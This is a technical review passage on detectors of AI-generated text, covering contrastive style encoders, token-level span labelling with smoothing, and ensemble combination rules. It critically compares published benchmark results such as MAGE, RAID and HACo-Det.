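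### What the choice of pairs rewards

A simple model shows why the pairs matter so much. Suppose the encoder gives style a weight *w*, which training can change, and topic a weight 1 − *w*. Two texts then have a similarity of *w* if they share only style, 1 − *w* if only topic, 1 if both and 0 if neither.

| Positive | Negative | Similarity to positive | Similarity to negative |
|---|---|---|---|
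| Same author, same topic | Other author, other topic | 1 | 0 |
| Same author, other topic | Other author, same topic | *w* | 1 − *w* |
| Same author, same topic | Other author, same topic | 1 | 1 − *w* |

With the first kind of pairs, *w* has no effect on the loss, and the encoder could separate the training texts perfectly by topic alone. With the second kind, attending more to style lowers the loss sharply. At a temperature of 0.1, raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.0003. With the third kind, attending to style also lowers the loss, but the loss is already 0.007 when *w* is 0.5, so training would do little to raise *w* further.

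Encoders trained to recognise human authors behave much as this model predicts. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared several that differ mainly in their training pairs. LUAR's positive pairs are any two texts by the same author. People tend to return to the same subjects, so topic is often a clue to the author. CISR's positive pairs are texts by the same author on different topics. *STEB* tested how well the encoders could tell whether two passages had the same author, using three sets of passages in which topic was progressively less helpful. One version of LUAR scored 86.8, 73.6 and 61.1 out of 100, while CISR scored 79.4, 70.7 and 65.6. CISR did better only on the third set, where the passages had no subject matter in common.

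Models trained to distinguish human authors are not necessarily good at detecting machine text. On *STEB*'s standard tests for AI-written text, the plain encoder DeBERTa scored 36.0 without training on style, while the same version of LUAR scored 28.2 and CISR scored 22.8. *STEB* attributes DeBERTa's result to its pretraining, in which it learned to spot tokens that another model had replaced.

### DeTeCtive

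DeTeCtive arranges authors like a family tree. A text by one generator should be most similar to other texts by that generator, less similar to texts by other models from the same company, less again to those from other companies, and least similar to human texts. Training enforces this with three contrastive losses for each machine text:

1. The positives are texts by the same generator, and everything else is a negative.
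2. The positives are texts by other models from the same company, and the negatives are texts by other companies' models and by people.
3. The positives are texts by other companies' models, and only human texts are negatives.

Each human text has a single loss, with other human texts as positives and machine texts as negatives. This loss is weighted by three to balance the three losses for machine text. During training, a small classifier on top of the encoder adds a cross-entropy loss.

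The detector encodes all the training texts and stores their vectors in a database. To classify a new text, it encodes the text, finds the most similar stored vectors and uses their labels rather than that classifier's output. To cover a new generator or domain, a user encodes labelled examples and adds them to the database, leaving the encoder unchanged.

The main tests used MAGE, a dataset covering 10 domains and 27 generators, which *DeTeCtive* cites under its earlier name, Deepfake. The baseline was Longformer, a fine-tuned encoder that accepts long texts. The table gives average recall, which is the mean of two shares, that of human texts classified correctly and that of machine texts classified correctly.

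| Test on MAGE | Longformer | DeTeCtive | DeTeCtive with added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains and generators | 90.5% | 96.2% | – |
| Unseen generators | 86.6% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| Unseen domains | 68.4% | 82.6% | 89.6% |

DeTeCtive outperformed Longformer in all three tests, with the largest lead in unseen domains. Nearly all its errors there were human texts misclassified as machine-written. It recognised 97.0% of machine texts but only 68.2% of human texts, an FPR of about 32%, compared with 62% for Longformer. Its results varied greatly depending on which domain the researchers left out of training. It recognised 93.6% of human texts from the debating forum Change My View when that was left out, but only 23.2% from ROCStories, a collection of very short everyday stories.

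The added examples raised human recall in unseen domains to 84.1%, but they came from the supposedly unseen domains' own training data. For the news collection XSum, they included up to 4,729 human and 26,372 machine texts, all labelled. Adding fewer examples also helped considerably. The procedure avoids retraining, but it requires labelled texts from the new domain.

DeTeCtive's best cross-domain result comes from M4's English test. It was trained on texts from M4's five English domains and tested on student essays, some of them written by GPT-4, a generator absent from training. Its average recall was 98.4%, compared with 91.9% for a classifier with a plain supervised contrastive loss, 89.9% for Binoculars, and 88.7% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder. So a contrastively trained detector can do very well in a new genre, although the results on MAGE show that this depends on the genre.

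It is less clear how much of the success comes from treating generators as authors. Replacing the family tree with a plain contrast between human and machine text lowered average recall from 96.2% to 94.2%. Using the classifier's prediction instead of the nearest neighbours lowered it to 93.2%. Both comparisons used familiar domains and generators, so they do not show which part of the design helps on unfamiliar text.

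### Treating human texts as outliers

In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) reran DeTeCtive on MAGE and found it much weaker on unfamiliar text, with an AUROC of 0.956 on familiar sources, 0.843 on unseen generators and 0.765 on unseen domains. The last two figures are surprisingly low given the original results. A detector that outputs only a verdict has an AUROC equal to its average recall, so the original results would correspond to at least 0.92 and 0.83 if DeTeCtive's finer scores added any useful information. The rerun may therefore have used different data or settings.

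Zeng and colleagues object that a detector such as DeTeCtive trains the representations of all human texts to be similar, although a restaurant review and a physics abstract by two different people may have little in common except that no machine wrote them. Human writing is also much more varied than any training set. The researchers prove that, if the training set differs enough from the human writing a detector meets in use, some classifier will have nearly the lowest possible loss in training and a far higher loss in use. They do not prove that training will find such a classifier.

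Their alternative models only machine text. It computes the average vector *c* of the machine texts in the training set, then trains the encoder $\phi$ to bring machine texts close to that point:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{one-class}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^{2}$$

The sum includes only machine texts. A text far from *c* in any direction counts as human. Zeng and colleagues add a contrastive loss with the same form as DeTeCtive's to push human texts away. The combination had an AUROC of 0.983 on familiar sources, 0.979 in unseen domains and 0.934 on unseen generators. With an ordinary classification layer, the AUROC on familiar sources was 0.890.

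### Texts with more than one author

People often revise a generator's draft or ask a generator to polish their own. Two detectors from 2025 add these mixed texts to the family tree, but in different places.

*FAID* (Ta, Cao Van and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human, machine and collaborative texts. It treats each model family, such as GPT or Llama, as one author, on the grounds that a company's models share much of their training. For a machine text, one set of positives contains all other machine texts, and a narrower set contains only those from the same family. For human and collaborative texts, the broadest set of positives includes both kinds, with machine texts as negatives. A narrower set separates human from collaborative texts, and a third groups collaborative texts by the model family involved. The learned space therefore need not separate models within a family, and at the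 broadest level it groups a human draft polished by a model with human writing.

He and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DeTeCtive, derived most of the tree from data. They assembled 16.4 million texts in 1,204 categories, such as human drafts polished by Gemini 1.5. They first trained an encoder with every category as a separate class, then built a tree by repeatedly merging the categories whose average vectors were most similar. They then retrained the encoder, using categories on nearby branches as positives and those on distant branches as negatives.

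He and colleagues tried grouping mixed texts with human texts, with machine texts, or separately. Grouping them with machine texts worked best, with an average recall of 97.9% over four test sets, against 96.2% for the worst option. Even light involvement by a model seems to leave traces that outweigh the human ones. This is evidence against FAID's broadest grouping, although He and colleagues tested classification into two classes and FAID uses three.

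FAID's accuracy differs sharply between new generators and new domains. Ta and colleagues trained it on student theses and paper abstracts in English and Vietnamese, then tested it on new model families (Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2), on English-exam essays, and on both together. The table compares its accuracy with that of a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier and T5-Sentinel, a detector built on the language model T5. Random guessing among three equally common classes would be 33% accurate.

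| Test | FAID | RoBERTa classifier | T5-Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | 95.6% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| Unseen generators | 93.3% | 75.7% | 86.0% |
| Unseen domain | 62.8% | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| Both unseen | 66.6% | 62.9% | 57.1% |

FAID's accuracy fell by about two percentage points on the new generators and by 33 on the new domain, as one would expect from its training pairs. Training treated machine texts from four model families as positives for one another, which rewarded the encoder for finding features the families share. Both training domains were academic, so no positive pair linked formal prose with another kind of writing. However, the essay test was small, starting from only 150 human essays.

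### Pairs that answer the same prompt

CLAID, which Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues describe in *Contrastive siamese network for detecting AI-generated text across domains and models* (2025), compares texts two at a time. It is a Siamese network, meaning that two copies of one BERT encoder with identical weights each process one text. Its positives are two machine answers to the same prompt, usually by different generators. Its negatives are a human and a machine answer to the same prompt. The loss uses the distance *d* between the two vectors and has no temperature:

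$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,y\,d^{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-y)\max(0,\,1-d)^{2}$$

Here *y* is 1 for a positive pair and 0 for a negative one. At a distance of 0.3, a positive pair adds 0.045 to the loss and a negative pair adds 0.245. Negative pairs at a distance above 1 add nothing, so training no longer pushes them apart.

These are the third kind of pairs in the simple model above. Both texts in every pair share a subject, so the detector cannot use the subject to tell which pairs contain a human text. But a machine-written essay is never the positive for a machine-written medical answer, so training does not bring machine texts from different domains together. CLAID does not need it to, because it judges a new text as it was trained, by comparing it with a machine answer to the same prompt, and classifies it as machine-written if the two are close enough. If the prompt is unknown, a language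 model guesses it and writes the answer, which makes each verdict slower and more expensive.

Di Gisi and colleagues report 99% accuracy on a mixture of HC3 and two essay collections, DAIGT and OUTFOX, compared with 97% for a fine-tuned BERT classifier. All three collections were also in the training data, although the researchers present this as a test of generalisation across domains. A mixed-domain test like this shows that one detector can handle several familiar domains at once, but it gives little evidence of how the detector would perform on an unfamiliar one.

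Even the in-domain scores may be too high. The researchers built 6,000 DAIGT pairs from 1,500 essays, so each essay appears in eight pairs on average. They describe splitting the pairs to balance the labels, but unless they also kept the training and test essays separate, almost every test essay would have appeared in a training pair.

In a stricter test, with training on HC3 and OUTFOX and testing on DAIGT, CLAID's accuracy was 85%, compared with 78% for logistic regression and 68% for BERT. The advantage over BERT is much larger than in the mixed test, which supports the pairing idea. However, CLAID's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on the new collection, even though DAIGT, like OUTFOX, consists of argumentative essays on school topics.

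### Style without author labels

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, avoid choosing pairs when they train their style encoder. They define style as whatever a paraphrase changes. The training works as follows:

1. Mistral-7B paraphrases a post that a person wrote on Reddit.
2. A frozen encoder turns the original post into a vector that represents its meaning, and a trainable encoder turns the same post into a second vector.
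3. Another language model receives the paraphrase and both vectors and tries to reproduce the original post.
4. Training adjusts the second encoder so that the reconstruction becomes more accurate.

The paraphrase and the first vector already supply the content, so the second vector helps most when it encodes the wording and punctuation that the paraphrase lost. Training the meaning encoder as well made detection less accurate, as one would expect if the two vectors then encoded more of the same information.

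The resulting encoder, LUSR, can recognize a generator's texts from a few examples. The researchers averaged the vectors of five texts from one generator and scored other texts by their similarity to that average. They measured the area under the curve only for FPRs up to 1%, scaled so that guessing gives about 50. LUSR scored 96 on M4 texts and Amazon reviews, and the best earlier style encoder scored 89. An encoder of meaning scored 62, so the subject matter of the examples contributed little. With one example, LUSR scored 69, the same as Binoculars scored without any.

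The encoder had never seen these domains or generators, but the examples came from the same domain and generator as the machine texts it had to find. Without such examples, the researchers needed labels, so they trained LUSR further on MAGE with the one-class loss of Zeng and colleagues and an InfoNCE loss with machine texts as positives and human texts as negatives. Unlike DeTeCtive's training, this never pulls the representations of human texts towards each other.

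### How much topic remains

The argument for a style space depends on topic having little influence on it, but direct tests show that topic remains important. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews gave encoders a sentence and two candidates, one with the same style but different content and the other with the same content but a different style. LUAR placed the style match closer only 5% of the time, CISR 24%, LUSR 25%, and StyleDistance, which was trained on synthetic pairs designed to separate style from content, 30%. Better training pairs clearly help, but all four encoders still placed the sentence with the same content closer in most cases.

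An encoder trained on positive pairs that cross domains can still retain domain information. He et al. trained their encoder to group all human texts together, but when they plotted its vectors for essays, arXiv abstracts, stories and news, the human texts were separated from the machine texts and still formed different clusters by domain. This is consistent with DeTeCtive's errors on MAGE. Many of its positive pairs linked different domains, but human texts from an unseen domain could still form a new cluster nearer to stored machine texts than to stored human ones. Adding labelled examples from that cluster to the database would correct the mistake, which may be why adding such examples helped much more with new domains than with new generators.

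The AUROCs on MAGE give no clear advantage to contrastive training on new domains:

| Detector | Unseen domains | Unseen generators |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| DeTeCtive, rerun by Zeng and colleagues | 0.765 | 0.843 |
| One-class loss with contrastive loss | 0.979 | 0.934 |
| LUSR with both losses | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Longformer, the ordinary classifier, ranks texts from unseen domains better than LUSR and far better than DeTeCtive in the rerun. Its poor average recall of 68.4% in DeTeCtive's comparison must therefore be largely due to a badly placed threshold, so DeTeCtive's lead of 14 percentage points does not show that its representation space separates the classes better. The one-class detector does best on new domains but hardly better than Longformer on new generators, whereas LUSR with the same one-class loss shows the opposite pattern. Different teams produced these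 figures, so small differences may reflect the set-up. Results for contrastive detectors are also uneven outside MAGE. Sandhan and colleagues' detector transferred to one unfamiliar dataset but failed on another.

Some apparent successes on new datasets involve genres that the detector was trained on. DETree had an AUROC of about 0.99 on DetectRL without training on that dataset, compared with 0.84 for Binoculars. But DETree's training data include scientific, news, story and Yelp texts from MAGE, which cover the same four genres as DetectRL. On Beemo, a collection of generators' answers and edited versions of them, Binoculars did better than DETree on answers that no other model had edited, with an AUROC of 0.839 compared with 0.816. Adding ten labelled examples of each type of text from Beemo left DETree at 0.816.

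## Detectors that judge token by token

Token-level detectors keep information about each token, whereas a contrastive detector turns a whole passage into one vector and so cannot show where a person stopped writing and a generator took over. Some token-level detectors label each token as human or machine, which can show where the change occurs. Others give one verdict per document, using a trained model that takes the full sequence of token probabilities as input. An unsupervised score would average those probabilities into a single number.

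### From token scores to labels and verdicts

Sequence labelling means giving every token a label. Researchers usually fine-tune an encoder to classify each token, rather than the whole text, as human or machine. This requires training texts with a label on every token, which researchers obtain by having a generator rewrite or continue known parts of human documents.

A detector that judges each token alone can switch labels back and forth within a phrase. Authorship in real mixed documents rarely switches this way, because people and generators mostly contribute whole phrases or sentences. Smoothing reduces the switching by replacing each token's score with an average over its neighbourhood. A conditional random field (CRF) does so by learning a score for each pair of adjacent labels and picking the label sequence with the best total score.

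Getting from token scores to a verdict on the document takes another choice. The detector can use the mean of the scores, the maximum, or the mean of the *k* highest (top-*k*). Suppose a token-level detector gives these scores to two ten-token passages:

- Passage A, in which a machine wrote tokens five to seven: 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2
- Passage B, which a person wrote, with one odd word: 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1

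With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict depends on the method:

| Document score | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.36 (human) | 0.24 (human) |
| Maximum | 0.90 (machine) | 0.90 (machine) |
| Mean of the top three | 0.87 (machine) | 0.47 (human) |
| Maximum after averaging each token with its neighbours | 0.87 (machine) | 0.40 (human) |

The mean misses the insertion because seven human tokens dilute it. The maximum catches it but also flags passage B because of a single word, an error that becomes more likely in longer texts. If each human token had an independent 1% chance of a high score, a human text of 500 tokens would have a 99% chance of containing at least one. The top-three mean classifies both passages correctly, as would any *k* from three to six. With *k* = 2, passage B would score 0.60 and be classified as machine-written, and with *k* = 8, passage A would score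 0.43 and be classified as human. Which values work depends on the length of the insertion, which isn't known in advance.

### HACo-Det: words and sentences

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HACo-Det*, tested how well existing detectors can label individual words as human or machine-written. They took 11,200 human texts (news, stories, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles) averaging about 3,900 words. Four generators paraphrased runs of sentences over several rounds, until machine-edited fragments made up about 36% of the average text. Every rewritten sentence counts as machine-written, but a word in it counts as machine-written only if it was absent from the passage before the rewrite, so human and machine words can alternate within a sentence.

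The detectors labelled words, and each sentence then took the majority label of its words. The table gives the macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the human and machine classes. For unseen domains, it shows the range over four tests, each with a different domain left out of training. SeqXGPT is a trained network that labels words from their log-probabilities, and LRR is an unsupervised score that combines log-likelihood with log-rank.

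| Detector | In-domain, words | In-domain, sentences | Unseen domain, words | Unseen domain, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.831 | 0.966 | 0.776–0.830 | 0.904–0.964 |
| SeqXGPT | 0.513 | 0.674 | 0.450–0.490 | 0.458–0.573 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.459–0.491 | 0.432–0.552 |
| LRR | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.464–0.507 | 0.482–0.572 |
| Random guessing | 0.433 | 0.497 | 0.417–0.465 | 0.492–0.498 |

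DeBERTa was the only detector that could label words with any accuracy. Its sentence scores were much higher, as expected from majority voting. If each of 15 words had an independent 70% chance of a correct label, the majority would be right 95% of the time. Voting did little for the unsupervised scores because they were near chance on individual words, with in-domain AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.52.

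Several unsupervised detectors did better on news and stories when those domains were absent from training than they had in-domain. Su and colleagues suggest that papers and Wikipedia articles are longer and more varied, which makes it easier to generalise from them to more uniform domains. Another explanation at the word level is that news and stories contain more machine text than the other two domains, and a more even mix raises the macro F1 of any weak detector. The macro F1 of random guessing rose from 0.433 in-domain to 0.465 on stories, and LRR's rose by the same amount, from 0.475 to 0.507. The mix does not explain LRR's rise at the sentence level, from 0.516 to 0.572, but its AUROC there was still only 0.534. These changes are small, and the detectors barely work. DeBERTa got worse in all four unseen domains, by at most 0.062.

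Results were less regular for new generators. When training excluded a generator's edits, DeBERTa's word F1 was 0.854 on Llama-3's edits, above its in-domain score, and 0.768 on GPT-4o's. DeBERTa had more trouble when the method of mixing human and AI text changed. It transferred poorly between HACo-Det and SeqXGPT-Bench, which uses a different revision procedure, in both word and sentence labelling.

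Su and colleagues also used the word labels to estimate what share of each document a machine had written. DeBERTa's estimates were off by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Plain log-probability had an error of only 10.9 points, even though its AUROC for words was 0.482, slightly worse than guessing. A detector can evidently come close to the true share while marking the wrong words, so a reasonable "percentage AI" figure is not evidence that it highlighted the right passages.

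### Smoothing scores in coauthored text

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, avoid training on token labels. They start with an existing token score, by default one from AdaDetectGPT, a relative of Fast-DetectGPT with a learned scoring function. Single scores are very noisy, so they average each with its neighbours, giving closer tokens more weight. How wide the window should be is the main difficulty, and their bound on the error of the smoothed score shows why:

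$$\text{mean squared error}\;\le\;\Delta^2\pi^2+\frac{2\kappa\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the average scores of machine and human tokens, $\pi$ is the share of the window's weight that falls on tokens by the other author, $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of a single score, and *n* is the effective number of tokens in the average. The factor $\kappa$ is 1 if the scores are uncorrelated and grows as neighbouring scores become more correlated. A wider window raises *n*, which shrinks the second term, but it also raises $\pi$ once the window crosses a change of author.

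If a window covers seven tokens on each side of a token and the author changes after the next three tokens, 4 of the 15 tokens in the window belong to the other author. With equal weights, $\pi$ is 0.27. Weights that fall linearly with distance reduce $\pi$ to 0.16, while *n* drops only from 15 to about 12.

No single window width suits both the middle of a long passage and its edge, so Lu and colleagues choose a width for each token. They compute the smoothed score over wider and wider windows, with a confidence interval for each. They then use the widest window for which all the intervals up to that point overlap. When a window includes much text by the other author, its average moves away from the earlier ones and the intervals no longer all overlap.

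To test this, they split human texts into blocks, kept the opening sentences of each block and had the small model Gemma-2B write the rest. The table shows the median AUROC for ranking tokens within a document.

| Human source | 2-sentence blocks, raw | 2-sentence blocks, smoothed | 16-sentence blocks, raw | 16-sentence blocks, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.614 | 0.720 | 0.604 | 0.948 |
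| News | 0.601 | 0.761 | 0.555 | 0.889 |
| Essays | 0.571 | 0.682 | 0.525 | 0.739 |

The raw scores are only a little better than guessing. Smoothing helps most when each author's stretches of text are long, as the bound implies. In the shortest blocks, the adaptive window did slightly worse than a fixed 15-token window with equal weights.

The more informative test used CoAuthor, a collection of 1,445 stories and essays that 63 volunteers wrote with sentence suggestions from GPT-3. The smoothed score had a median AUROC of 0.765 on these texts, while a DeBERTa labeller that the researchers had trained on Yelp reviews with machine continuations had 0.491, no better than chance. The labeller had reached between 0.741 and 0.833 on synthetic mixtures of news, stories and essays.

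These figures measure ranking within documents that have two authors, not how often the method would wrongly flag the work of someone who wrote alone. The method turns scores into labels by splitting each document's tokens into the two groups with the least internal variation. Taken literally, this rule would find a "machine" group in any document whose scores vary at all. Lu and colleagues tested one fully human abstract on their public website, which flagged nothing, but one abstract is too few to estimate the FPR.

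### Finding spans in scientific papers

*Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text via Contrastive Learning and Structural Calibration* (Yin and Wang, 2025) introduces Sci-SpanDet, which relies on labels and on the structure of the text. It starts from SciBERT, an encoder for scientific writing, and adds a contrastive loss that treats paragraphs as positives if they have the same kind of author and come from the same type of section. It therefore compares methods sections with other methods sections, since these differ in style from introductions no matter who wrote them.

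A CRF then tags each token as the beginning of a machine span, the inside of one, or human text. Separately, two small classifiers estimate how likely each token is to start or end a span. The detector scores a candidate span from token *b* to token *e* as

$$\sum_{t=b}^{e}\ln P(\text{inside}_t)+\varphi\,\ln P_{\text{start}}(b)+\varphi\,\ln P_{\text{end}}(e)$$

where $\varphi$ sets how much the boundaries count. If two candidates overlap too much, only the better one survives. The boundary terms have real work to do here, because every logarithm is zero or negative and the sum alone would favour very short spans. During inference, the detector also keeps each paragraph's probability consistent with the mean, maximum or top-*k* of its token probabilities. Without that constraint, the F1 for spans fell from 0.744 to about 0.71.

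Sci-SpanDet had an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.871 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.723 for a RoBERTa classifier, on 100,000 samples of scientific text that GPT, Qwen, DeepSeek and LLaMA models had polished or rewritten. Its F1 on machine text ranged only from 0.795 in philosophy to 0.814 in fundamental science. Yin and Wang do not describe leaving any discipline out of training, so this narrow range shows consistent performance on familiar fields rather than the generalisation across disciplines that they infer from it.

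For OpAI-Bench, a benchmark from June 2026, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models edit human documents in eight stages, from 15% of the sentences to all of them. Claude Haiku, one of the sentence-level detectors tested, flagged 72% of sentences in fully edited scientific abstracts but only 27% in fully edited news. It also flagged 47% of sentences in human abstracts and 8% in human news, so the difference between the domains is largely due to how readily it flags any text. Half-edited documents were often harder to classify than either extreme, but the type of edit changed along with the amount, and the hardest stage was also the one in which models compressed the text.

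### SENTRA: learning from the sequence of probabilities

The second kind of token-level detector classifies a text as a whole, without locating the AI-written parts. *SENTRA* (Plyler, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two models as Binoculars, Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Binoculars reduces their output to a ratio of two averages, while SENTRA keeps the token-by-token sequence and learns which patterns in it indicate AI-written text.

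1. Both Falcon models process the text, up to 512 tokens. Each token becomes a pair of numbers, the negative logarithms of its probability under the two models. Because the models divide text into the same tokens, the two sequences line up.
2. A small layer turns each pair into a vector of 768 numbers and adds a vector for the token's position. The words themselves never enter the detector.
3. A Transformer encoder with eight layers, the same type of network as BERT, processes the whole sequence. Each position can draw on those before and after it, so the encoder can respond to patterns such as a run of predictable tokens followed by a surprise.
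4. An extra vector at the start collects information about the whole text, and a final layer turns it into a human-or-machine score.

Before training on labels, Plyler and colleagues pretrain the SENTRA encoder on 600,000 unlabelled web texts to give it a useful representation of probability sequences. An unchanged RoBERTa model encodes each text's words, while SENTRA encodes its probabilities. An InfoNCE loss treats the two vectors from the same text as a positive pair and vectors from different texts as negatives. Any information about a text's subject in the probabilities would also help match them to its words, which creates some tension with the aim of the pretraining.

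The tests covered 24 domains: eight from RAID, six from M4GT (an extension of M4) and ten from MAGE. For each domain, the researchers trained a detector on the other domains in the same dataset and tested it on the one left out. On MAGE, they also left out groups of generators. The table shows the average AUROC, followed by the worst for any one domain or generator group.

| Test | SENTRA | SENTRA without pretraining | RoBERTa | Binoculars |
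|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAID, unseen domains | 0.925 / 0.870 | 0.909 / 0.855 | 0.909 / 0.844 | 0.820 / 0.794 |
| M4GT, unseen domains | 0.930 / 0.871 | 0.928 / 0.839 | 0.882 / 0.828 | 0.891 / 0.790 |
| MAGE, unseen domains | 0.942 / 0.860 | 0.938 / 0.846 | 0.883 / 0.744 | 0.617 / 0.529 |
| MAGE, unseen generators | 0.936 / 0.880 | 0.935 / 0.899 | 0.871 / 0.699 | 0.618 / 0.147 |

Pretraining SENTRA raised every average, but by 0.004 or less outside RAID, and most clearly helped the weakest domains. The worst result on unseen generators fell, although Plyler and colleagues describe pretraining as improving both the average and the worst case throughout. SENTRA had most of its advantage on M4GT and MAGE without pretraining. The second scoring model mattered more than pretraining. With only one of the two Falcon models, the unpretrained version's AUROC on M4GT fell from 0.928 to 0.894 or 0.881,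 depending on which model remained.

The comparison with Binoculars is the most striking, because both detectors use the same two models. On text from GPT-J, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.147, which means it usually rated the human text as more machine-like. SENTRA reached 0.975 without having trained on GPT-J text. It had apparently learned from labelled examples from other generators that machine text can be unpredictable, which a fixed ratio like the one Binoculars uses can't account for.

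RoBERTa is a less convincing baseline here because it failed to train properly on some splits, and on M4GT's peer reviews its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.186 over three runs. In other researchers' tests, Longformer, another fine-tuned encoder, had about the same AUROC as SENTRA on MAGE's unseen domains. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, RoBERTa had a higher F1 than SENTRA in all eight RAID domains. SENTRA is a strong detector on unfamiliar domains, but these results don't establish that it is better than the best encoder that takes the words themselves as input.

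### Correcting token scores with their neighbours

A way to use the sequence with less compute is to correct an existing unsupervised detector's token scores before averaging them. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026; not the DetectRL team) argue that random sampling by the generator leaves an error in each token's score that simple averaging doesn't correct. They point out that adjacent tokens have more similar scores than distant ones, and that scores vary more near the start of a text. A proof for a single-layer Transformer motivates both patterns, and measurements on student essays with full-size models show the same patterns.

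Their correction treats each token as having an unknown label that probably matches its neighbours' labels, an arrangement called a Markov random field. It rescales the detector's scores to between 0 and 1 and reads each as a probability $q_t$ that the token is machine-written. It then updates all of them several times. With a single weight *w*, the update would be

$$\ln\frac{q_t'}{1-q_t'}=\ln\frac{q_t}{1-q_t}+2w\sum_{j}\beta_j\,(2q_j-1)$$

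where *j* runs over the two neighbours, and $\beta_j$ is close to 0 at the start of the text and close to 1 later on. A neighbour above 0.5 pulls the token up and one below 0.5 pulls it down. If *w* is 0.5 and a token at 0.2 stands between tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 late in a text, the sum adds 1.4 to its log-odds of −1.39, and the token moves to 0.50. The real version has four weights, so that human and machine neighbours can have different effects, and it learns them from labelled documents. The original detector then combines the corrected scores as before, with the opening tokens counting for less.

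Wu and colleagues tested transfer between arXiv abstracts, stories, news and Yelp reviews. The correction improved log-likelihood and log-rank in most combinations of training and test domain. When they fitted the weights on Yelp reviews and tested on news, the AUROC rose by about 0.11 for one score and 0.18 for the other. But in two of the transfers to arXiv abstracts, the TPR at a 1% FPR fell by 2 and 4 percentage points.

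The gains across generators were larger. Training on essays by GPT4All raised log-likelihood's TPR at a 1% FPR from 52.4% to 77.9%. DetectGPT's average AUROC rose from 0.441 to 0.920, and on one generator from 0.179 to 0.985. Removing noise is unlikely to explain all of this gain, since random error pushes an AUROC towards 0.5 and not far below it, so the labels must have supplied information that the original score lacked. Fast-DetectGPT improved on average but fell from 0.753 to 0.593 on essays by Claude, so the correction can make some scores perform worse.

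Two further experiments help explain the results. For log-likelihood and log-rank, most of the improvement came from giving less weight to the opening tokens, which doesn't require modelling neighbouring tokens. The correction also has only four weights, so it has little room to memorise a training set. When the researchers replaced it with a three-layer neural network, the network sometimes did as well on the generator it was trained on but much worse on others.

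Neighbour corrections work over short distances. *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) adds information about the whole text. Its method skips the unstable opening and measures five properties of the remaining scores: their variance, the mean and variance of the differences between adjacent scores, and the mean and variance of the differences between scores half the remaining text apart. All five tend to be lower for machine text. The method divides each property's range into intervals and records the share of training texts in each interval that were machine-written. If a new text falls into intervals with shares of 80%, 70%, 60%, 90% and 50%, the detector multiplies their average, 0.70, by a learned weight and adds the result to the corrected score.

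Wu and colleagues report that the combination improves detection across domains and generators. The added part brings back some dependence on the training domain, because its intervals are fixed in advance and a genre with naturally steadier scores would fall into the "machine" intervals. Luo and colleagues found that other scores based on fluctuation can reverse when the generator samples at a high temperature, and the added part has the same weakness.

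### Less topic, but little evidence per token

A detector that uses only probabilities cannot learn that certain words are common in its human training texts, which should help it on new subjects. Lu and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained two detectors on the same mixed Yelp reviews: DeBERTa, which uses the words themselves, and SenPred, which uses only the mean and standard deviation of each sentence's token scores. SenPred did far better on the volunteers' real documents (0.685 against 0.491), but DeBERTa scored higher in all nine settings on synthetic news, stories and essays, which were all new domains. New subject matter therefore apparently doesn't explain DeBERTa's poor result on the volunteers' documents. Those documents also differed in generator and in how human and machine text alternated, and either could be responsible.

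Token probabilities also depend on topic, since a routine subject makes any text more predictable. Each token's probability gives little evidence of who wrote it. In HACo-Det, where the labels could change from word to word, even the trained SeqXGPT was not much better than random guessing. Smoothing has few tokens to combine when an author's contribution is only a few words long.

Short documents pose the same problem. Plyler and colleagues found that RoBERTa beat SENTRA in only two of MAGE's ten unseen domains, HellaSwag (0.874 against 0.860) and ROCStories (0.888 against 0.882), both of which consist of very short passages. These differences are within the variation between training runs, but SENTRA had no lead in either domain, whereas it led in the other eight, by as much as 0.20 on news.

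## Ensembles of detectors

Detectors that use different information often fail on different texts, so combining them in an ensemble can correct some of their errors. *LuxVeri at GenAI Detection Task 3* (Mobin and Islam, 2025) lists an example from RAID. At a 5% FPR, Binoculars caught 93.5% of the texts generated by Cohere but only 44.7% of those by MPT-30B, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder caught 54.2% of Cohere's texts and 80.0% of MPT-30B's. An ensemble that kept the better result for each generator would beat both detectors, but it would have to do so without knowing which generator wrote the text.

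### Combination rules

The simplest way to combine detectors is to average their scores. Weighted averaging gives some detectors more influence than others, with the same weights for every text. Stacking trains a second model, often a logistic regression, on the detectors' scores for labelled texts. Routing adds a gate, a network that processes each text and picks one or a few detectors to classify it.

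Suppose three detectors give a machine-written text scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The plain average is 0.47, so with a threshold of 0.5 the ensemble misses the text. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 raise the score to 0.67, and the ensemble catches it. A gate that picks a single detector could raise the score to 0.9 by choosing the first, or lower it to 0.1 by choosing the third.

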